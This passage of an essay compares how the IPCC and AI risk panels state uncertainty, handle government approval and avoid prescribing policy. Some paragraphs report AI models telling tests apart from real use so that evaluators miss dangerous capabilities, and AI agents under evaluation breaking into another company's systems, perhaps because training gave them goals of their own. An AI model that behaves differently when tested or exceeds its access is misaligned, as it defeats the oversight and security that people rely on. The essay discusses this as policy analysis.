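The town's expected loss ranges from 0 to 33 units without a wall and is always 10 with one. If the town compares only the worst cases, it builds the wall. Bradley and colleagues call this rule simple but arguably too cautious, because it ignores the rest of the range. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the mayor weights them equally, the expected loss without a wall is 16.5 units, so she builds. If she gives the worst case a weight of a quarter, the loss is 8.25 and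 she doesn't build.

That weight is a value judgement about caution, and here the mayor makes it instead of the panel. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, would tell her to do without the weight, settle on the best single probability she can, and maximise expected value as usual. But someone still has to choose that probability, and the panel's experts are better placed to do so than a mayor.

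None of these rules uses the confidence rating. One sensible use would be to demand more confidence when more is at stake. For a bus shelter on the promenade, the town could plan for a rise of "30 to 60 centimetres (medium confidence)". For a nuclear power station, it would want "20 to 150 centimetres (high confidence)", which is wider and so less likely to exclude the true value (both ranges are invented). A panel could serve both builders by publishing both ranges, but if it published only one, it would be choosing between them.

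### The ice sheets in the fourth report

The IPCC made a real choice of this kind in 2007, when its fourth report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster. The authors thought published research gave them no basis for a number, and they said that they had left it out.

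The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly calls the disclosure "a wispy, flagging gesture" in a chapter on uncertainty in De Pryck and Hulme's *Part IV* (2022), which covers the IPCC's procedures. She points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top. The authors disclosed the caveat, but a planner who missed it and took the range from the summary would have thought that 59 centimetres was close to the worst case.

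O'Reilly, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer had earlier suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought scientists value restraint so highly that they want stronger evidence for an alarming claim than for a dull one. In effect, scientists set the threshold as if a false alarm were worse than a missed danger. For the scientists themselves, this may be true. The report that left out the ice sheets also exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt, and the exaggeration caused the panel much more trouble. But a town that built its levee too low would suffer far more from the omission.

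The glacier mistake also shows that the panel did not always err in the same direction, so two cases from one report can't establish a general habit of erring low. But they do suggest why such a habit might exist. Critics can point out an exaggeration as soon as it is published, whereas it may take decades to prove that a projection was too low.

The IPCC changed its practice with its guidance for the fifth report, which told authors to describe the full range of outcomes that matter for decisions, including the extremes. The sixth report said, with low confidence, that sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. A coastal town can ignore that possibility when it builds a bus shelter but take it very seriously when it chooses a site for a power station.

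Paying more attention to extremes still requires a value judgement. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that economists who play down possible catastrophes probably fail in their duty as advisers. He cites estimates by the economist Martin Weitzman and a co-author that if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the median warming would be 2.5°C, but there would be a 3 per cent chance of more than 6°C. By the formula, anyone who thinks missing such a danger would be more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm should want the warning, and most people probably do think so.

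But as M grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and a panel would have to warn of every catastrophe it could imagine. Weitzman encountered the same problem in a simplified model, where he found that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to reduce the risk. He could avoid this absurd result only by capping the value of civilisation, and he doubted that anyone could justify a particular cap ethically.

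### The evidence dilemma

People who assess AI have less evidence on which to base their confidence than climate scientists do. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call their evidence uneven. Harm from AI-generated media is now well documented, but the evidence on dangers from future systems comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

The International AI Safety Report conveys confidence mostly in ordinary words. The summary and introduction of the 2026 edition attach no percentages to terms such as "likely" and "plausible", and give no confidence ratings. The report considers it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically by 2030, which rules out very little. But the edition also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation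 to acceleration.

Both editions are better at reporting disagreement. According to the 2025 summary, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. Readers learn what each group believes, but not how large it is or which group has the better evidence.

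On loss of control, the 2026 summary states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" and, surprisingly, does not indicate how confident its authors were. It defines loss of control strictly, as a situation with no clear way to regain control, so the breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face a few months later does not refute the statement. But a reassuring claim needs a confidence rating at least as much as a warning does.

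A probability scale would probably suggest more precision than anyone has about unprecedented events. A confidence scale would be easier to adopt, since authors would only have to judge how much evidence there is and whether it agrees. The claim that AI systems can find flaws in software would score high on both amount of evidence and agreement, while any forecast of loss of control would score low. Much of this information is already in the AI Safety Report, but readers have to gather it from the text.

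The ratings would also have to reflect how good the tests are. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and that the test never fails a safe model. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If models learn to spot tests and it catches only half, that chance is about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm would treat a model as dangerous above a 10 per cent chance, so a pass would reassure them only in the first case.

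Some companies have already acted on a threshold lower than "more likely than not". In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for governments' choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage in the meantime. These are F and M again, but now they depend on when governments act. The report doesn't state how bad either mistake would be, so it leaves the threshold to governments, as the rule requires. It does take the position that waiting carries a risk too, so it doesn't support treating inaction as the safe choice until harm is proven.

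The dilemma is less stark when governments can act in stages. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recommends policies that would work tolerably well in many possible futures and that governments can adjust as they learn more. The Dutch government plans its flood protection this way. In the invented town, the mayor might spend 2 units on foundations that can carry a higher wall later. Incident reporting could be a similar first step for AI, since it costs relatively little and produces the missing evidence. But this approach works only if the evidence arrives before the harm. Flood planners usually have decades to adjust, but AI capabilities can change between one yearly report and the next.

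### Uncertainty without reassurance

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to choose its words under these conditions in its September 2026 brief, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. According to its web page, the panel does not estimate how probable severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The page adds that stopping the agents this time does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief makes no forecast of a severe loss of control, but the panel doesn't take its own uncertainty as a sign that people will be able to keep AI systems in check.

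This is careful and correct. "Nobody can show that the agents will escape" does not imply "the agents won't escape", just as finding no extra tumours among 50 rats did not show that the lowest dose was safe. But without a probability, a minister has to consider anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If she looks only at the worst case, she should accept almost any precaution that costs less than the catastrophe, but if she wants proof before she acts, she should do nothing. The brief is consistent with both responses, so it is neutral but not especially helpful.

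Other parts of the press release are much bolder. The claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" has no hedge or confidence rating. A panel can reasonably be surer of the past than of the future, but "unravelling" describes a trend, and a reader can't tell from the release how much of the evidence for it comes from a single summer.

The panel also offers two explanations of the incident. Its default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Its "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. Douglas found the same kind of choice in the dioxin dispute, where scientists with different background assumptions drew different conclusions from the same rat data. If governments wrongly treat the breach as a security lapse, a fault in training may persist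 in every later model. If they wrongly blame the training, companies may escape pressure to fix ordinary security. Tucker and colleagues worry more about the second mistake, and they question the panel's choice of this incident for its first brief. The panel lowered both risks by including both explanations, though it clearly wants readers to remember the one about training.

The UN panel could have given a numerical probability for loss of control. The IPCC's guidance allows authors to base a probability on a formal survey of experts, and the panel could survey its own 40 members. There is a respectable argument against doing so. The IPCC's "Special Report on Emissions Scenarios" (2000) declined to say which scenario was most likely, because the outcome depended on what people would decide to do. Loss of control also depends on people's decisions, and a frightening estimate might lead governments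 to take precautions that make it wrong. A conditional estimate would avoid most of this problem. With invented figures, it might read: "If companies go on training and testing agents as they do now, members put the chance of a severe loss of control by 2035 at anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent." A range that wide would at least show ministers how much the experts disagree.

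## Who approves the text

IPCC authors decide how confidently to state their findings, but governments can make them revise that decision. Government delegates go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line before it is published, and a sentence stays in only if no government objects. The AI panels have no such step, so their authors have more freedom and governments have less reason to stand by the result.

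### From draft to gavel

Governments start shaping a summary long before the session at which they approve it. They agree on the report's outline, read a full draft, and comment twice on the draft summary, which about fifty of the authors write. Drawing on five years of watching the IPCC at work, O’Reilly, Vardy and colleagues found in *Inside the IPCC* (2024) that authors often censor themselves at this stage, dropping sentences and figures that governments have attacked.

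The approval session usually lasts a week. Staff project the draft on a large screen, delegates propose changes to each sentence, and the authors judge whether the underlying chapters support them. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair bangs a gavel to approve the sentence, which turns green on the screen. If a few delegations object, the chair can send them to a huddle at the back of the room. If more object, they go to a "contact group", which meets separately and is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line.

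The authors' main protection is that the summary can include only what the chapters support. This mattered in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the fifth report's summary on cutting emissions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the draft attributed 80 per cent of recent emissions growth to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to count from 1970 instead of 2000, and said the share would then be lower. The authors agreed to the longer period. The approved sentence attributes about 78 per cent of emissions growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and about the same share since 2000.

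The authors can keep false sentences out, but they can't stop governments from removing true ones. If each of the 107 governments in Berlin had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a given sentence, the sentence would survive about a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.34). Real delegations block far less than this, because most of them want a summary and many hardly speak. Still, very little opposition is enough to block a sentence, and authors know this when they write the draft.

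A government that keeps objecting can have its dissent recorded in a footnote, but delegates hate to see their country named there. In 2022 China alone objected to a passage on the risks of temporarily passing 1.5°C of warming. After somebody suggested a footnote, the dispute ended with a few caveats added and the main finding intact. The threat of a footnote is much less effective when a dozen countries object at once.

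### What approval buys

The main benefit of government approval is what IPCC leaders call ownership. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that delegates who have accepted a finding are expected not to dispute it later in treaty talks. Campaigners have also used the approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

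Delegates can also improve a text. The Berlin draft said that global emissions fall by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050 in scenarios that would probably keep warming below 2°C. Several developing countries called these numbers prescriptive and wanted them removed. They were wrong, because the numbers were conditional on the 2°C goal. But the approved paragraph is better than the draft, because it also gives the cuts for two less ambitious goals and so shows more of the options.

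Approving a summary doesn't stop a government from disowning the report. In 2018 the United States did not block the summary of the special report on 1.5°C, but put on record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. At the next climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. The four governments had to do this in public, though, and about a text that the IPCC's member governments had just agreed on.

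One drawback of this process is exhaustion. Authors told O'Reilly and colleagues that a few delegations drag out the talks until everybody else gives in. "At 4 am you just say yes," one said. The session for the sixth report's final summary, in 2023, ended 49 hours late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home.

Obstruction does not fully explain why countries fight over the summary. Only about a third of contributors to the sixth report came from the Global South (De Pryck 2023, *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*). A country whose scientists had little part in writing the chapters has more reason to contest the summary.

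### Berlin, April 2014

The more serious drawback is that governments can remove findings that nobody has shown to be wrong. In Berlin they removed four figures. One showed carbon dioxide emissions by region. The other three sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's total emissions, how these had changed, and how the carbon dioxide it emitted at home compared with the amount emitted to produce the goods it consumed.

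The draft figures mattered to the negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement, even though none of them contained a recommendation. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on a list of industrialised countries. The figures grouped countries by income instead, and showed emissions rising steeply in upper-middle-income countries, which by then included China.

The authors defended the income groups on scientific grounds, saying that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed and that four groups best captured the differences between countries. Opponents answered that income doesn't "capture history", meaning who caused the problem, and that the World Bank's categories had nothing to do with climate. They preferred to divide countries into developed and developing. The authors thought this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still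 low.

The opponents also had a reasonable statistical objection to how the authors had sorted countries, which was by their income at a single date. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries were equally poor in 2000 and emitted 100 units each. By 2010 one has industrialised and emits 300, while the other is still poor and emits 110. If the countries are sorted by their income in 2010, the richer group's emissions have tripled and the poorer group's have risen by 10 per cent. If they are sorted by their income in 2000, both belong to a single poor group whose emissions have roughly doubled.

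That is a good reason to explain the method in a note or to show the figures both ways, but a poor reason to delete them. On the last day of the talks, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on method, but several countries still refused. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair, announced that there was no consensus and proposed deleting all four figures. Britain, the United States, Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico were among those who protested, so the dispute wasn't simply between rich and poor countries.

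The authors then asked to at least include references to the figures in the full report. Saudi Arabia, China, India, Qatar and Egypt opposed this as well. The philosopher John Broome, who was there as one of the report's authors, recalls in *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014) that the Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection to the deletion and listing the missing figures. At about 4.15 in the morning, Brazil suggested a note stating that income groups were relevant to science but not necessarily to policymaking. The IPCC could hardly accept that, because it exists to be policy-relevant. In the end Saudi Arabia got its way, and the references were left out as well.

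The IPCC's (2014) official account of the session lists thirteen delegations that recorded reservations about the income groups: the Bahamas, Bolivia, Egypt, India, Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, Maldives, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. China is not on the list. Several delegations made the statistical objection in identical words in their written statements. Bolivia conceded that the groups could be appropriate for scientific results, but perhaps not for making policy.

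Broome writes that the figures contained no scientific error and that governments "censored" them for purely political reasons. He doesn't discuss the statistical objection, but that objection can't explain why the same countries fought to remove the references to the chapters, where a reader could have checked the method. The figures remain in the longer Technical Summary and in the full report, but few ministers will look for them in a report of 2,000 pages.

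David Victor and his co-authors also complained in print about the income figures, and Robert Stavins about a similar fight over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. De Pryck recounts that the authors complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers instead of *for* them. Belgium's delegate had warned against this during the session. Victor's group wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

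Using the objectors' preferred categories would not have ended the problem. In 2022 the draft of the next summary on cutting emissions did divide countries into developed and developing, in a figure on investment, and this time the United States objected. The authors offered to remove the division, but China vetoed that, and the figure was dropped. Research supported both ways of grouping countries, and each helped some governments' case in the treaty talks. Governments objected to both figures because they were relevant to policy, even though neither made recommendations.

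### What happened to the ethics passages

Broome's section of the Berlin summary did better. It covered the ethics of climate policy, and governments quickly found they couldn't agree on it in the main hall. He and his fellow authors spent three and a half days in a contact group, working from eight in the morning until midnight on a single page, which grew to three. Delegates sent photographs of the screen to their capitals and took instructions by phone.

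The hardest issue was whether to mention a "right to development", as developing countries wanted. On Wednesday night delegates drafted text among themselves while the authors watched. They produced two versions, one that developed countries would reject and one that developing countries would. One delegate warned the authors privately that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. The authors replied that they would then no longer be the summary's authors and would be free to tell the press what they liked, and that the IPCC had heavily publicised its inclusion of ethics. This calmed the delegates, and the section passed at 1.20 on Friday morning, to applause.

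Broome calls the surviving passages "mauled" but "not entirely empty", which seems about right. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes some of the changes. The draft had called climate change a "global commons" problem, a term some countries feared might have legal implications. The approved text calls it a problem of collective action and keeps the original term in a footnote that denies any such implications. It also mentions a "right to promote sustainable development" instead of a right to development. Some developing countries also asked to remove a passage on opening up markets because it was prescriptive.

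The governments did keep a statement that climate policy involves value judgements and ethical considerations. Critics such as Brown and Havstad accuse the IPCC of hiding the values in its work, but this part of the approved summary is open about the role of values in choosing policy.

Broome wonders whether a similar threat could have saved the income figures. It might have, because the IPCC relies on its authors' unpaid work and the authority of their names. But at 4.30 in the morning the authors were scattered around the hall, some of them half asleep, and nobody organised a threat.

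### Reports that no government approves

The AI Safety Report gives governments a much smaller role. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which "provided technical feedback only". China and Saudi Arabia both have nominees, but neither country can delete a figure. Bengio and colleagues sent the same consolidated draft to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and used the comments where they thought it appropriate. A government's nominee therefore formally has no more power over the text than a company does.

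Pachauri told the IPCC's members that they own the contents of its reports. The same cannot be said of the governments that supported the International AI Safety Report, because it is independent of them. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of these governments.

The UN panel is even more independent of governments, and states also wanted it to be independent of the UN itself. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of June 2026, explains that UN agencies compete for money and responsibility over AI. Governments therefore limited the UN to administration and logistics and left the content to the panel's members.

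Oweke thinks such bodies need a balance. Governments trust those that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, but scientists need the freedom to report evidence that governments would rather not see. Too much government involvement damages the science, and complete isolation makes it irrelevant to policy. Berlin is good evidence for the first danger. The UN panel is more exposed to the second and has tried to earn governments' trust partly through restraint. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies when it presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

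A government that dislikes a finding has different options in each body.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Weaken or block the sentence | Record a reservation, or disown a text that governments approved |
| AI Safety Report | Comment on the draft, if it has a nominee | Withhold its support |
| UN AI panel | No power over the text | Ignore the report, or oppose renewing the panel's mandate |

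### The American refusal of 2026

The United States has already used one of these options. It backed the AI Safety Report in January 2025 but not the second edition in February 2026. Bengio confirmed the decision and said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions before declining to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. Officials may have objected to something in the text, and may also have wanted to stay out of another international project, since the United States had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

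If the reason was the text, leaving out recommendations did not make the report acceptable. That would not be surprising, since governments in Berlin rejected figures that only described emissions. A finding that AI companies' safety measures are inadequate can be just as unwelcome to a government that doesn't want to regulate them. If the reason was a general retreat from international bodies, the report's wording hardly mattered, and a right to approve it probably wouldn't have kept the United States in.

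The US retreat was only partial. An adviser from the White House's science office spoke at the UN's Geneva meeting in July and stressed AI adoption and economic growth, though taking part in a discussion commits a government to less than signing a report does.

Refusing to back the AI Safety Report was also easy. In 2018 American officials had to explain how they could approve a summary without endorsing it, but in 2026 they had approved nothing and could leave without comment. Their refusal did little harm to the report, which Bengio's team published without American support. With a veto, the United States could have demanded changes first or stopped publication altogether.

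The most informative documents from Berlin are the signed reservations, in which governments had to state what they objected to and why. An AI panel could invite governments to attach similar statements to its report without letting them change the wording or veto it. Readers could then judge the objections for themselves. It would also be a little more awkward for a government to refuse its support without giving a reason, because readers could see that its statement was missing.

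## Who recommends when the panel does not

The rule against prescribing policy covers only what a panel publishes. Its chair can still tell an interviewer what governments should do, an official can present the findings alongside his own demands, and governments can ask another body for advice. People who hear a recommendation made in any of these ways may think it came from the panel.

### What the IPCC asked of its leaders

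In March 2010, after the row over Himalayan glaciers, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. Their report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that IPCC spokespeople had not always kept to the rule against prescribing policy, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It also advised IPCC leaders to avoid giving personal opinions when they discuss the panel's reports, because listeners may mistake even a carefully worded opinion for the IPCC's position.

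The review gives no evidence for the word "only", though later experiments on trust have tested the claim. It does report that many respondents to its questionnaire complained about leaders who seemed to be advocating policies. It also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, even for its chairman. Pielke had questioned the chairman's work advising energy companies, but the reviewers did not investigate that complaint.

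The IPCC's first attempt to control what its authors said went badly. On 5 July 2010, while the review was under way, it sent its new authors a letter telling them to "keep a distance from the media" if anyone asked about their work for the panel. Ten days later the IPCC (2010) apologised and explained that it had only meant they should not speak for an organisation of 194 states.

The rules that followed were more sensible. The IPCC (2011) accepted new guidance on communications, and a draft strategy from the IPCC (2012) stated that the organisation "does not engage in advocacy". Under the strategy's implementation plan, which the IPCC (2018) has revised twice, authors may talk about their own fields but must make clear when they are speaking for themselves. The plan acknowledges that the media and the public "will not always observe this distinction". It also advises senior officials against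 writing forewords for interest groups.

By 2021 the strategy asked spokespeople to avoid statements that "could be interpreted as advocacy", according to *Communications* (2022), a chapter on how the IPCC presents its work. This standard is hard to meet because listeners can interpret almost any remark about climate change as advocacy.

### Where IPCC authors draw the line

Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the physical science group for the 2007 report, met the standard by declining to answer. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* quotes her as saying "it's not my role to try to communicate what should be done".

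For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen (2020) interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC. They accepted the value-free ideal, that moral and political values should stay out of scientific advice, and applied it to their public statements as well as to the reports. But most also felt a moral responsibility to be more than neutral advisers. Gundersen points out that this responsibility, like the aim of being useful to policymakers, challenges the ideal they accept.

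*Science for transformative change* (2024) describes how IPCC experts try to stay on the right side of the line. In interviews with 18 of them in 2020, the experts mentioned three methods:

- They write about options and consequences and avoid saying who is responsible for emissions.
- They start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement.
- They describe climate change in terms that politicians already use.

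Only the second method, which produces conditional statements, has much to do with prescription. Leaving out who emits the most avoids quarrels with governments, but naming the biggest emitters would not be a recommendation. Using politicians' own terms makes a report easier to accept, but also more likely to reflect their assumptions.

Scientists who want to say more than the panel does often try to speak "as a citizen". Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 people who work on climate science or its communication in the United States and Britain. Some had found that audiences still treated them as experts, however clearly they said they were giving a private view. One said that journalists interview scientists because they are scientists, "not because you're a random citizen they pick off the street".

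Messling and colleagues also describe how scientists can become advocates without meaning to. A scientist presents her results to officials, thinks a new policy is obviously needed, and sees none adopted. She concludes that the officials haven't understood and explains the results again. But they may have understood and disagreed about what to do, as Minister B did about licensing. By treating a disagreement about values as a gap in knowledge, she has started to campaign for the policy.

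Saying nothing can also be risky. One interviewee who had kept quiet about climate policy found that people took this as support for the other side.

### Pielke's charge against the IPCC

Pielke thinks advocacy has spread from the IPCC's leaders to its reports. In *The Political Agenda of the IPCC*, Pielke argues that a core group with shared political views has captured the panel and that its agenda is "transformational change".

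As evidence, Pielke compares the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessment reports. The fifth, from 2014, used "transformation pathways" to mean the various technological routes to stable greenhouse gas levels, and said there was no single route. The sixth defines transformation as a reorganisation of whole social and economic systems, including lifestyles and social norms. It discusses "inner transitions" in people's beliefs and says that "degrowth pathways", in which societies cut emissions without economic growth, "may be crucial" for meeting social goals as well. Pielke concludes that the IPCC must choose between assessment and advocacy.

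These passages are weaker evidence than he suggests. The sentence about degrowth is only a conditional statement that degrowth "may" be crucial to the goals listed there. A panel that reviews research on cutting emissions can hardly leave out research on consuming less. Pielke concedes that someone could build a different political story from the sixth report's nearly 10,000 pages. A year before the volumes he quotes came out, other critics complained that the IPCC relied too much on the language of economic growth. That complaint is hard to reconcile with capture by a group that favours degrowth.

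All 18 IPCC experts interviewed in 2020 thought the panel had largely avoided prescribing policy. But they were judging their own organisation, about two-thirds of the people approached did not take part, and the interviews took place before the sixth report came out. One interviewee said that when reports appear, the heads of the IPCC talk about urgency in ways that sound "a little bit or a lot like advocacy". *Science for transformative change* also concludes that the boundary between relevance and prescription has moved gradually "without any discussion or decision".

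So Pielke is probably right about a drift, at least in how the IPCC's leaders talk. When the panel announced its final summary in 2023, it wrote of "taking the right action now", which plainly expresses approval. But it could correct that by editing its announcements. Pielke also suggests that the political agenda helps explain what he considers errors on extreme weather and a reliance on implausible scenarios. He calls this a hypothesis and offers no test of it.

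### Bengio as chair and as researcher

Bengio chairs one AI assessment, co-chairs another and takes part in public campaigns, so he has to keep his roles apart more often than most IPCC authors. In an interview with Transformer for the launch of the 2026 AI Safety Report (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Then, speaking as a researcher, he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they had with nuclear weapons.

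The International AI Safety Report describes the drawbacks of international coordination as well as the benefits, while Bengio, in his own work as a researcher, gave only the case in favour. A researcher may fairly do that, and the comparison suggests that the rule against recommending policy changes what he writes as chair.

Some of his personal positions go much further. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he stressed the need for regulation and proposed a technical remedy, AI systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. In October 2025, the same month his team published the first update to the AI Safety Report, he signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The call had more than 1,500 signatories, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey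 Hinton join global call*. They want the ban to stay until there is strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

That last condition makes his position awkward. Governments that adopted such a ban would need someone to tell them whether scientists agreed, and the obvious candidates would be the two bodies that Bengio leads. A cautious sentence about the evidence, which now binds nobody, could then keep the ban in place.

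The 2010 review of the IPCC pointed to the conflict-of-interest policy of the US National Research Council, which distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest. A panel can balance strong opinions by appointing people with different views, but should avoid conflicts of interest if it can. Signing an open letter is evidence of a strong opinion, so by this standard Bengio need not resign, but each panel needs senior people who disagree with him.

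### "Do not wait"

The UN visibly separated the roles of official and scientist when it launched its AI panel's first report on 1 July 2026. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, Guterres spoke first and drew "a single lesson" from the findings: as AI advances without common rules, governments and the public lose influence over where it leads. He told governments "do not wait". Then he left, "in full respect for the panel's independence", and Bengio and Ressa took questions by video.

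The panel's report describes the evidence dilemma without saying whether it is worse to act too early or too late. The Secretary-General answered that question when he said "Do not wait". His advice requires a judgement that losing influence over AI is worse than regulating it badly, and it is reasonable for a Secretary-General to make that judgement. But Ressa welcomed another of his lines, "We can no longer say we did not know", and repeated it several times, which made the separation between assessment and recommendation less clear.

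Journalists kept asking the panel for recommendations. A reporter from Al Jazeera wanted to know why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that if the panel recommended policies, its work "would become very politicized" and it would be less able to provide evidence. Ressa admitted that this might "sound like a cop-out", but said that leaving out prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". In 2024 Bengio had written that, "as requested", the AI Safety Report made no recommendations, but now he defended the rule on its merits.

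An AFP reporter argued that the IPCC of 30 years ago had also mostly explained the science, that "it didn't work", and that many IPCC experts had since begun telling governments what to do. The reporter asked whether the UN's AI panel should be able to make some recommendations too. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. That example supports the rule against recommendations less well than he suggested, because the summaries follow the same rule and governments still deleted figures from them. The UN panel is better protected from such wrangling by governments' lack of a veto over its text than by the rule.

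Under questioning, both chairs came close to making recommendations. Bengio said that most countries could do nothing on their own about the concentration of AI in a few places, and invited his audience to draw their own conclusions. When a Reuters reporter asked whether this meant a broader initiative would be necessary, Bengio answered, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Ressa described the passage on moving governance from content moderation to system architecture as the report's "strongest directional claim". In UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026), she also called the risks of AI "too high". That judgment depends on what level of risk is acceptable, which the evidence doesn't establish.

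Ressa told reporters that the findings were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on every one. That breadth of agreement is a good reason to trust the findings. But requiring consensus removes reassuring claims as well as alarming ones when only some members accept them, so it doesn't follow that the situation is worse than the report describes.

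Officials and campaigners can also change a finding as they turn it into a demand. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C found that in pathways that keep warming at or close to 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030. The *Guardian* presented the report as a warning that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. According to *Communications*, the campaign groups Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement took up the deadline, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. A statement about what one target would require had become a date after which it would be too late to limit a catastrophe. Some prominent climate scientists objected, but the IPCC issued no official correction.

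### Bodies that may recommend

At the launch, Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to meet. But the Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, which leaves little time to turn findings into policies, so somebody else has to work out proposals for it to discuss.

The UN did have an expert body that recommended policy, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres set it up in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including the scientific panel, the Dialogue and a global fund for AI. It chose not to propose an international AI agency. The body stated its values, which it took from the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals, but these are too broad to settle how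 much innovation to give up for a given gain in safety. It also made its recommendations nearly two years before the panel published any findings.

Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation reviews trials, disease records and economic models, and then itself recommends whether the health service should offer a vaccine. Regulations from 2009 require the government to carry out the recommendation in England, as far as is reasonably practicable, if the health secretary has asked the committee about a national programme and the committee shows that the programme would be cost-effective.

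The committee can go this far because the main value judgement is public. When it considered a vaccine against meningitis B in 2013 and 2014, the accepted threshold was about 20,000 pounds for each extra year of healthy life. If λ is that threshold, Q the healthy years that a programme gains and N the number of children who receive the vaccine, the most the health service should pay per child is

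C = λ × Q / N

Suppose, with invented figures, that vaccinating 700,000 babies gains 1,000 healthy years. At a threshold of 20,000 pounds per healthy year, the spending limit is about 29 pounds per child. If the threshold rises to 30,000 pounds, the limit is about 43 pounds. Someone who thinks a year of a child's life is worth more can see that the threshold is the number to dispute. In the real case, the committee at first found the vaccine unlikely to be cost-effective at any price, then recommended it in March 2014 on condition that the price was low enough.

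| | UN AI panel | High-level Advisory Body on AI | British vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | Recommend vaccination programmes |
| Basis for conclusions | Published research and members' expert judgement | Consultations and members' judgement | Trials, disease records and cost-effectiveness models |
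| Disclosure of values | No stated scale for weighing harms against benefits | Broad principles, with no weights | A published threshold, plus other judgements in its minutes |

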